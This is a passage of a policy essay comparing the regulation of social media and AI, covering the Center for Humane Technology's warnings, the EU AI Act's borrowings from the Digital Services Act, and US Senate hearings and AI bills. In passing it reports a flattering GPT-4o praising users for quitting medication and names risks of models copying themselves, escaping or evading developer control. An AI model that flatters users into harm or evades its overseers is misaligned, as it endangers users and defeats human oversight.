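After one presentation, the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the figure, saying it came from a single question with around 150 responses. He replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) reports the exchange and notes that the plane comparison reappeared within weeks in a New York Times article by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) reported their warning that irresponsibly released AI threatened the "foundations of our society".

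The Daily Beast also complained that only 3% of the people contacted had answered the question, but this is partly because the survey sends each question to a random portion of respondents, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. With 150 people chosen at random, a result near one half has a margin of error of about eight points. A larger concern is whether the 17% who replied resemble the 83% who did not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation and suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. AI Impacts replies that its invitations do not mention risk. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

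The median of 5% is a fairly solid measure of what researchers guess, but nobody knows whether their guesses are any good. The plane comparison has also held up better than its critics expected. It cited the opinions of people who had published conference papers, most of whom were not building the AI systems in question. But in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who is building such systems at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

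### A moral panic with a new object?

The Daily Beast accused Harris and other social media critics of hastily switching subjects when AI researchers with more frightening stories began to take their audience. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the historian of the techlash, and the policy analysts Thierer and Barkley made a broader case in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They listed the New York Times article among their examples of extreme rhetoric, citing its line "We have summoned an alien intelligence." They worried that such language would lead legislators to adopt strict rules that prevent useful inventions. Their signs of a panic include religious imagery, allusions to dystopian films, calls for sweeping intervention and silence about trade-offs.

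The Center fits some of this description. In 2026 Harris was still proposing a "No WALL-E law" and a "No HAL 9000 law", references to films about idle humans and a murderous computer. But he has also acknowledged trade-offs. The talk said repeatedly that AI would bring medical discoveries and other benefits, and Harris told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he would refuse a cure for cancer, the disease that killed his mother, if it also released "some demon into the world".

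Weiss-Blatt and colleagues define a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology. This definition would cover a response to a dangerous technology too, and they accept that the label does not make a technology harmless. To show that the Center's fears are exaggerated, a critic has to examine them one at a time, as Swisher did with the survey.

Raskin answered sceptics in advance. He told the audience that people at parties would ask them to point to the harm, and that this would be hard, "just like social media". Harm can be real even when it is difficult to trace to a single post, but a speaker who treats missing evidence as expected makes the claim very hard to test.

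### Design or ownership

Tarnoff and Weigel criticised Harris and his allies from the opposite direction, calling them "tech humanists" who blamed addictive design and proposed better design but ignored the fact that a few billionaires owned the services everyone depended on. The Center's early advice included turning a phone's screen grey and charging the phone outside the bedroom. Zuckerberg could adopt such ideas because they required him to give up so little. Sheryl Sandberg, his deputy, expected the shift to "time well spent" to create "more monetisation opportunities".

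The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, thought the AI talk repeated the fault because it described a race without discussing the economics of the technology industry, though he valued its attention to intimacy. The disagreement matters for whether companies should agree to slow down together. Such an agreement is part of the solution if racing is the main problem, but if the main problem is that a few companies own the technology, an agreement among them could concentrate ownership further.

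The group's later work addresses some of this. It supported the lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers Sewell Setzer, who had an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT. In 2026 it published an "AI Roadmap" with seven principles, which its staff discussed in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. The main legal idea is that AI is a product, so its maker should be liable for unsafe design, as a carmaker is. Companies have argued that a chatbot's output is speech. The AI LEAD Act, a bill sponsored by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would write the product approach into federal law. The staff also called for independent testing before release, protection for whistleblowers, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and taxes that favour employing people over replacing them.

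Liability is very different from turning phone screens grey, because a company that is held liable has to pay whether or not it agrees with Harris. The staff also objected to AI that concentrates power in a few companies. But the measures they described would govern how those companies behave without changing who owns them, so Tarnoff and Weigel's objection still has some force. Harris also still lists turning a phone grey as part of what he calls "the human movement".

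### How far the message travelled

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, introducing the recorded talk, said that *The Social Dilemma* had reached 100 million people in 190 countries and 30 languages. These are the group's own figures, and the number of countries mostly reflects where Netflix operates.

The coverage listed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* changed subject abruptly in March 2023. No title from July 2022 to March 5, 2023 mentions AI. The list has 22 entries between March 10 and April 19, nearly all about AI, and at least five of them concern Snapchat's chatbot. The timing fits the Daily Beast's theory of a hasty switch, but it fits the group's own account equally well, since GPT-4 came out in the same weeks.

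Harris also signed the letter calling for a pause in AI training, and he gained access to politicians. In June 2023 he was among the experts who met President Biden in San Francisco, and the Daily Beast reports that he was invited to a Senate meeting on AI along with Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The Center for Humane Technology also lists articles about California's 2023 executive order on AI, and a press release from an Illinois state senator about experts she had invited to testify on social media. This shows that officials wanted to hear from the group, but not that the group changed any of the rules they wrote.

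AI safety researchers also influenced the Center. The extinction figure came from them, and Harris said that he and Raskin had asked "all the top AI safety people that we know" what would help most, and that the answer was to slow public release. The Center added an audience that already distrusted Facebook and a story about Facebook that made the advice easy to understand.

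## European law from platform rules to the AI Act

Harris and Raskin wanted governments to act on AI before it became as hard to restrict as social media. The European Union was already writing laws on both. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms in December 2020, after four years of scandals that included Cambridge Analytica. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Working papers from the AI Act negotiations show that negotiators borrowed some ideas from platform law, but most of those ideas never reached the final text.

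### What very large platforms have to do

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these companies must look for systemic risks arising from the design or use of their services. Article 34 of the law names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
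- harm to fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors, and to people's physical and mental well-being

Companies must consider how their recommender systems and advertising contribute to each risk, and Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires them to reduce that risk. Independent auditors check the companies' compliance every year, and approved researchers can request internal data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

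The list covers most of the techlash's complaints, but the term "systemic risk" is older. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces it to finance, where it describes a failure that spreads through the whole system. She points out that hardly anyone had experience measuring such risks in technology. A study of disinformation about the war in Ukraine, published by the Commission in 2023, suggested that the more dangerous the content was, the smaller the audience it needed to count as a systemic risk.

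### How systemic risk entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most of the rest alone. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. On December 6, 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on the draft. Negotiators therefore had to work out most of the rules for general-purpose models during 2023.

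The best evidence of borrowing from the DSA is a negotiating note of October 17, 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed extra duties for very capable models and for general-purpose systems used "at scale", defined as 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. Both numbers were in brackets because they were still open to negotiation. The 45 million figure is the same as the DSA's threshold, though the note gave no source for it.

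The note also proposed that approved outsiders, called "vetted red-testers", probe models for weaknesses. It explicitly modelled this scheme on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first. It cited the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps to enforce the DSA, as an example for a new AI Office within the Commission.

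The number of users mattered less with each draft. The Council of the EU's draft of November 28 no longer used the 45 million figure. It counted a model as a systemic risk if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train or had at least 10,000 business users. The agreement negotiators reached in December lowered the training threshold to 10^25 operations and made the number of users just one of several factors the Commission may consider when designating a model below that threshold.

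A company can roughly count training operations by multiplying its computers' speed by the time they run. With 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. Kutterer traces the idea of regulating models this way to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group concerned mainly with advanced AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, had suggested 10^26 operations as a simple sign that a model might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The AI Act combined a duty much like the one on platforms with a threshold from researchers who worried about far more powerful AI.

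| | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | The same user figure in a 2023 draft, later dropped |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Inferred from the similarity |
| Disputing the label | In court | By first arguing to the Commission that the model poses no such risk | Kutterer sees a parallel with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
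| Outside checks | Yearly audits; data for approved researchers | Evaluations by the Commission; no yearly audit or similar right for researchers | Testing scheme explicitly based on the DSA, later dropped |
| Supervisor | The Commission | The AI Office, within the Commission | The DSA's research centre cited as an example |
| Largest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

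The final law most resembles platform law in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the evidence that this duty came from the DSA is indirect. Kutterer writes that the structure follows the DSA's, with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the largest. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the division into two tiers "probably borrowed" from the DSA. Borrowing is very likely, since the same Commission had just started enforcing the DSA and both laws use the term "systemic risk". But legislators could have thought of stricter rules for bigger companies without platform law, and in 2023 AI companies were themselves sorting models into levels of danger.

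The Act's explanatory text lists the risks the Act is meant to address. Some could have come from the DSA, such as damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Others are AI safety concerns: help with building weapons, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the Commission's 2021 draft banned AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or exploited people's age or disability, to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Commission officials illustrated the article with examples that had little to do with social media. In one, an inaudible sound played in lorry cabs kept drivers going for longer than was safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. In another, a talking doll coaxed a child into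 dangerous challenges.

The final version is broader. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and protects people made vulnerable by poverty or other social circumstances. The harm must now be "significant" but can be financial. The AI must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they would not otherwise have made. The techlash may have made manipulation by software seem urgent, but legislators took this last test almost word for word from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive was written before Facebook had a news feed, to protect shoppers from dishonest traders.

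More importantly for feeds, the 2021 draft covered only systems used "in order to" distort behaviour, while the final text also covers those that have this effect. The draft would not have covered Stuart Russell's imagined feed, which makes its users more extreme without anyone intending it, but the final law might. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission accepted that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without its makers intending it.

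A regulator would still have to prove that a particular feed had changed people's decisions and done them significant harm, and researchers have struggled to show even the change in decisions. The advertising industry also followed the article closely. FEDMA, a European marketing federation, covered it in its advice to negotiators, *AI ACT* (2023). The Act's explanatory text now states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

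### The attempt to list feeds as high-risk AI

In its position of June 14, 2023, the European Parliament added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, as defined in the DSA, to the AI Act's list of high-risk AI. If this had become law, Facebook's feed would have been in the same legal category as software that screens job applicants, and platforms would have had to document how their recommender systems worked, control the quality of the data behind them and have people oversee them.

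The proposal had apparently failed by September 25, 2023. A Council of the EU note from that day contained a compromise list of high-risk uses that differed from the governments' own position only in its treatment of small firms, and the governments had never proposed to include recommenders. Two months later, the Council listed twelve subjects still in dispute, and recommenders were not among them.

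Neither covering note gives a reason. The most likely reason is overlap with the DSA, under which the largest platforms had just submitted their first risk assessments at the end of August. Parliament had foreseen this objection and argued that complying with the AI Act would help platforms comply with the DSA. The laws would also have done different things, since the AI Act's high-risk rules require a company to check and document a system before using it, while the DSA mostly requires it to look for harm from a service that is already running.

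Two narrower items connected with the techlash reached the high-risk list. Parliament proposed the first, AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, which excludes software that only helps a campaign with its logistics. The second is AI that places targeted job advertisements. The Commission's draft had mentioned "advertising vacancies", and both Parliament and the governments changed this to refer to targeting. The change fits the complaints about job advertisements on Facebook, but the negotiating text does not mention those complaints.

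### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The AI Act describes companies' duties for their models only briefly, so a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning pioneer who had become one of the best-known advocates for AI safety, chaired one of the working groups.

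The code names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. Three are standard worries in AI safety: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which the code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. To qualify, the manipulation must target large populations or people who make important decisions. The definition emphasises long exchanges and influence that people cannot easily detect.

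Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with a chatbot changed people's views but personalisation added little. A company that tested only how well its model tailored messages would therefore probably miss most of the danger.

Manipulation could have been left off the list of main systemic risks in the AI Act's code of practice. In April 2025, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its own safety framework and left it to its usage rules. The code's first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but by the third draft, in March 2025, it was only something for companies to consider. Manipulation and discrimination had both been major complaints about Facebook, but manipulation was easier to group with weapons and loss of control because people could imagine it getting much worse as models improved.

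OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

### Does platform law suit AI models?

Some scholars had proposed regulating large models under the DSA. Kutterer saw a basic difference between platforms and model developers. A platform passes on its users' posts and has fairly little control over them, while a developer chooses its model's training data. A post can also reach millions of people, while a chatbot's reply goes to one person. But she thought the safeguards on models, which filter or refuse certain content, were much like content moderation.

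The number of users is a particularly doubtful measure of a model's danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may need only one user to do great harm. In October 2023, Google's lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems used "at scale" and warned that the proposed thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk. Google had an obvious interest in this, since few companies could more easily reach 45 million Europeans with a model. But its objection had merit, and negotiators dropped the tier.

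Computing power is also an imperfect measure. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought the threshold of 10^25 operations was too high, because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. He preferred 10^24, which would have covered the models behind ChatGPT's free version, Claude and Bard. Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful, because small models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

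Kutterer's most serious objection was to the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act covers risks "specific to" the most advanced models, but most of the dangers OpenAI listed for GPT-4, including disinformation and bias, had already appeared in smaller models. Read strictly, the law could exclude much of what people had complained about on social media. The code of practice avoids part of this problem by naming manipulation as a risk.

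The main reply to these critics is that a conventional product safety law would have been worse. The AI Act began as one, and *A law for foundation models*, an essay published by the OECD's AI policy group, argued that such laws work well for products with a narrow purpose, such as toasters and toys. A general-purpose model can do many things its developer never planned, so a law that requires the developer to keep looking for new risks suits it better than one that requires a single inspection before sale. This is a good argument for the DSA's method, but it does not help decide which models the law should cover.

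### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot placed under them (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

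*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, over three times the threshold. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, submit to audits and give researchers data. It had announced weeks earlier that it would sell advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, so it must also keep a public archive of them. Researchers are already using the same law to study Google's AI-written search summaries. AlgorithmWatch has requested data to find out whether the summaries draw readers away from news sites.

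Most ChatGPT use is not search, however. The DSA clearly applies when someone asks where to vote and ChatGPT looks up the answer on the web. It is much less clear whether it applies when the same person then says they feel suicidal and ChatGPT replies without searching. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision may reach further, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and the chat function could be one. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which is a less encouraging precedent for the broader reading.

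Stan also points out that classing ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI some protection, because under the DSA platforms are not liable for illegal material they do not know about. However, this protection covers content supplied by users, and ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, so it might not have helped OpenAI much.

The AI Act applies to the model behind ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT searches the web. To avoid duplication, the Act presumes that a company has met its duties on systemic risk if its model is part of a service that the DSA already covers. This presumption does not hold if the model poses significant risks that the DSA does not address. It probably does not hold for OpenAI's best models, because assessing a search engine's effects on elections and minors would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

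### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the deadline for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products such as machinery to August 2, 2028. The Commission had asked for more time because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay therefore covers the rules on targeted job advertisements and on AI meant to influence votes.

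Much of the argument over the amendment was about ordinary products. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the product safety laws listed in the Act to a section where the Act's requirements would not apply directly. The Council of the EU recorded "near unanimous opposition" among the governments in April 2026, then offered Parliament a package of six concessions.

The amendment also banned AI made to "nudify" people, or produce sexual images of them without their consent, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It is the part of the Act most directly connected to a social media company. The previous winter, users of X had prompted its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs and posted the results on the site. The Commission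 first responded by investigating under the DSA whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The new ban extends beyond X to any such tool, including small apps that the DSA's strictest rules do not cover.

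## The US Congress and the promise not to repeat social media

When the European Union wrote the AI Act, it could borrow from its own platform law. The US Congress had passed no comparable law, and many members regretted that. On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording about technology outpacing regulation. ChatGPT had written the text, and software trained on his Senate speeches had read it in a clone of his voice. Blumenthal then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the threats became real.

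Senators of both parties agreed with him. The comparison gave them a reason to regulate AI, but they drew very different conclusions from it about what the rules should be.

### Ten versions of the comparison

Of the 13 senators who spoke, ten compared AI with social media, according to the record that Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*. They had different failures in mind:

| Senator | What went wrong with social media | What they proposed or asked about for AI |
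|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Predators and toxic content reached children | Testing, disclosure of risks, access for researchers, liability |
| Durbin (D) | Child exploitation, bullying and drug sales, after Congress shielded platforms from lawsuits | Liability standards from the start |
| Graham (R) | Parents could not sue over a bullied child's suicide | Liability, and a licence that an agency can take away |
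| Hawley (R) | Companies used personal data to compete for attention | A right to sue for anyone harmed |
| Klobuchar (D) | Russian interference; local news lost out to the platforms | Action on false election information, payment for news, data for researchers |
| Coons (D) | Damage to several elections | Rules matched to risk, as in the EU |
| Padilla (D) | Poor moderation in languages other than English | Equal attention to other languages |
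| Ossoff (D) | Services designed to hold children's attention | Products that are safe for children |
| Booker (D) | A few companies gained too much power | An agency and safety rules, as for cars |
| Welch (D) | Disinformation and loss of privacy | One agency for both social media and AI |

The senators agreed much more about the past than about the remedy. Hawley preferred lawsuits because he thought federal agencies usually ended up controlled by the companies they were supposed to watch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was testifying, replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Blumenthal was open to a new agency but warned that companies would "run circles around" it unless it had enough money and scientific expertise.

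Nobody drew the idea of testing models for catastrophic abilities from social media. Graham arrived at the idea of licensing by comparing AI with nuclear power plants. Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company offered a model to 100 million people.

Some senators also acknowledged gaps in lawmakers' understanding. Coons said social media had done serious harm "that we don't fully understand". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, suggested that many members of Congress did not understand AI but might regulate it enthusiastically anyway.

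### "This is not social media"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Klobuchar that it was tempting to think about AI in terms of social media, but "this is not social media". He said that someone who asks ChatGPT for a piece of writing can check it or ask for another version, and that nobody else sees it unless that person shares it. When Hawley and Ossoff asked about companies that compete for attention, Altman said that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was so short of chips that it would rather people used ChatGPT less.

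He was right that rules on how a platform spreads posts would do little about a conversation between one person and a machine. But private conversations have their own dangers, as OpenAI found when a flattering version of GPT-4o praised people for giving up their medication. Altman's remarks about advertising described OpenAI's business in 2023, which has since changed. When Booker asked whether the company would ever sell advertisements, Altman said he "wouldn't say never", and by November 2026, Belli reports, ChatGPT was showing them to some users. Belli considers this a greater risk to privacy than advertising on social media, because a platform has to infer what people like from their clicks, while people tell a chatbot their secrets directly.

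Altman did ask for regulation. He proposed independent audits, an agency to license the most capable models, and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as one to check whether it could copy itself and escape. Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under these rules. Altman suggested the ability to change people's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create new biological agents. Fear of machine persuasion had spread with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and engineered pathogens were a standard worry in AI safety.

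Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Durbin was still impressed and said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

Altman had lost his enthusiasm for regulation by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He mainly objected to making companies get government approval before releasing a model, although he had asked for that kind of approval two years earlier. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) reports that he said there was no need for regulation, which is a little too strong.

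### What Zuckerberg and Haugen told the Senate

Durbin might have remembered Mark Zuckerberg's testimony of April 10, 2018, when Facebook's chief executive appeared before two Senate committees to answer for Cambridge Analytica. In the official record, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (U.S. Senate, 2019), Zuckerberg tells Graham that the real question is "what is the right regulation", not whether there should be any. Graham asked him to send proposals, but Facebook's written reply offered only to review and comment on proposed legislation. Zuckerberg also endorsed the Honest Ads Act, Klobuchar's bill on disclosure in online political advertising. She hoped Congress would pass it before that year's election, but it did not.

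Senators were warier of regulation in 2018 than they would be in 2023. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, said that many colleagues in both parties had been willing to let technology companies regulate themselves, though "this may be changing". Orrin Hatch of Utah warned against overregulation. He also asked how Facebook could survive without charging its users, and Zuckerberg's answer, "Senator, we run ads", became a popular joke about politicians who did not understand the internet. Hatch seems to have known the answer, since moments earlier he had explained that free websites get something else of value from their users and had made fun of people who claimed to be shocked by it.

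AI came up mainly as a remedy. Zuckerberg said that 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed had been flagged by software before any person saw it, and he hoped that software could handle the subtleties of hate speech within five to ten years. He also warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones unless they were free to innovate in areas like face recognition. Altman gave a similar warning about AI in 2023.

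Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had given Congress internal company documents, brought a more specific complaint on October 5, 2021. Her testimony, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), contradicted Zuckerberg's hopes for AI. She said Facebook's own research had found that its software could not adequately identify dangerous content. Her main point was that almost nobody outside the company knew what happened inside it. She compared regulating Facebook under these conditions to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway, without being able to crash-test one. She said new privacy rules would not be enough and Congress should start by giving researchers independent of Facebook full access to its data.

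Haugen also said that Facebook's products "stoke division, and weaken our democracy". Later experiments with Facebook's feed found little sign of this, so her claim goes beyond what anyone has shown. Her case for giving outsiders access to Facebook's data is stronger because it does not depend on how harmful Facebook is. If the harm is uncertain, outsiders need the data to assess it.

Senators at this hearing discussed several remedies that later appeared in AI bills. Blumenthal planned to pursue independent reviews of algorithms. As Connecticut's attorney general, he had sued tobacco companies for hiding what they knew. Thune described a bill that would explore a federal programme for whistleblowers at technology companies. Klobuchar said that Congress had done nothing on privacy or algorithmic transparency, and blamed "lobbyists around every single corner of this building".

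Her complaint weakens the senators' 2023 explanation that the technology had moved too fast for them. By then they had spent five years questioning Facebook's executives and critics, and they had plenty of bills to choose from. If lobbying and disagreement stopped those bills, starting earlier on AI would not have been enough.

### From hearings to bills

In April 2019 Booker, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke had already introduced a bill on algorithms in general, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but Congress never voted on it. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies, and smaller ones with data on more than a million people, to assess their important automated systems for accuracy, bias and threats to privacy. When Booker announced the bill, he said biased algorithms could keep people from ever learning that a house was for sale. That was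 also the complaint about Facebook's ad delivery, so the bill's timing is not the only evidence linking it to concerns about social media, though it also covered many systems that had nothing to do with social media.

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law in September 2023. It included the licensing that Altman and Graham had discussed and the right to sue that Hawley had proposed. It also called for protections for children, testing before release, access for independent researchers and a public database of incidents. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that had much less to do with social media. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for tests of dangers such as loss of control.

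California's legislature got further than Congress, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, complained that legislators usually waited for technology to do harm and then lamented it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licences the year before, opposed the bill and said such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, and said a smaller model used for something sensitive could be just as dangerous.

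Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, a year later. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Wiener had dropped the outside audits, so, as Belli points out, the law depends mainly on companies' reports about themselves, which Haugen had told Congress not to trust.

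### The fight over state laws

Many AI companies wanted Congress to override laws like California's so that they would have a single set of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had helped lead the Haugen hearing, proposed the amendment. She had negotiated a five-year freeze with exceptions for child safety laws, then turned against it. She said Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on privacy and children's online safety. Her statement is some of the best evidence that the experience of social media affected a decision about AI. That experience was not the only reason for the result, because governors and attorneys general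 from both parties had also objected to losing their states' powers.

The idea of preempting state AI laws soon came back. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

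On October 16, 2026, Politico published a weaker proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models and have 72 hours to report any such risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

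Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge rather than an agency decide whether to halt a model, and would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reports, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026). Involving a judge would make it harder for an administration to block a model for political reasons. But the government would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, whereas under Marcus's proposal a company would have to make the case that its model was safe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

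The backlash against Anthropic's leaked AI bill put the company, which has a reputation for promoting safety, on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Under this draft, the government could block a model for almost none of the harms the senators listed in 2023. A chatbot could spread false election information, discriminate against job applicants or drive a teenager to suicide without meeting the test. Other laws might still apply to those harms, but the draft shows how far some proposals had moved from the comparison with social media that first interested Congress.

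The main provisions in these proposals have different origins:

| Provision | Where it appears | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bias assessments | Algorithmic Accountability Act | Discrimination in advertising, hiring and court software |
| Access for researchers | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Social media, which senators cited in 2023 |
| Outside audits | SB 1047; in a weaker form, Anthropic's draft | Both: Haugen and Altman each raised them |
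| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 and SB 53 | Partly Haugen's example, partly complaints by OpenAI staff |
| Incident reports | The framework, SB 1047 and SB 53 | Aviation and computer security, though they also answer Facebook's secrecy |
| Tests or assessments for catastrophic risk | SB 1047, SB 53 and Anthropic's draft | AI safety |

Former OpenAI employees gave legislators a more direct reason to protect AI whistleblowers than Haugen had. In 2024 they revealed that the company had made them sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their shares. But some senators were involved in both debates. Chuck Grassley, who had chaired Zuckerberg's hearing, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and Blackburn and Klobuchar supported it.

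### Acting before the harm is clear

Most of the senators thought Congress should have acted sooner on social media and should therefore act early on AI. In MIT Technology Review's *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders recall that people once celebrated social media for helping democratic uprisings in the Arab world and later blamed it for misinformation and polarisation. They see five features of social media returning in AI: advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of content, services that are hard to leave, and monopoly.

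Their best argument is that legislators can write rules more easily before a service becomes hard to leave. An AI assistant that has learned someone's habits over several years is hard to replace, and a company with millions of such customers has both the money and the motive to fight new rules. Marcus made the same point when he told the Senate that bad decisions about social media "got locked in".

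But a technology is easiest to control when its effects are hardest to foresee, a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. In 2023 senators repeatedly raised the coming election, in which AI ended up mattering less than many people had expected. Marcus also mentioned a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a suicide, but senators discussed this much less. A law written that summer might have focused mainly on elections rather than on harm to chatbot users.

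Some early rules need less foresight than others. A duty to report incidents works even if nobody predicted them, and it gives legislators information they lack. But it prevents very little by itself, so it makes sense as a first step only if legislators are prepared to act on what they learn.

### Making outside access compulsory

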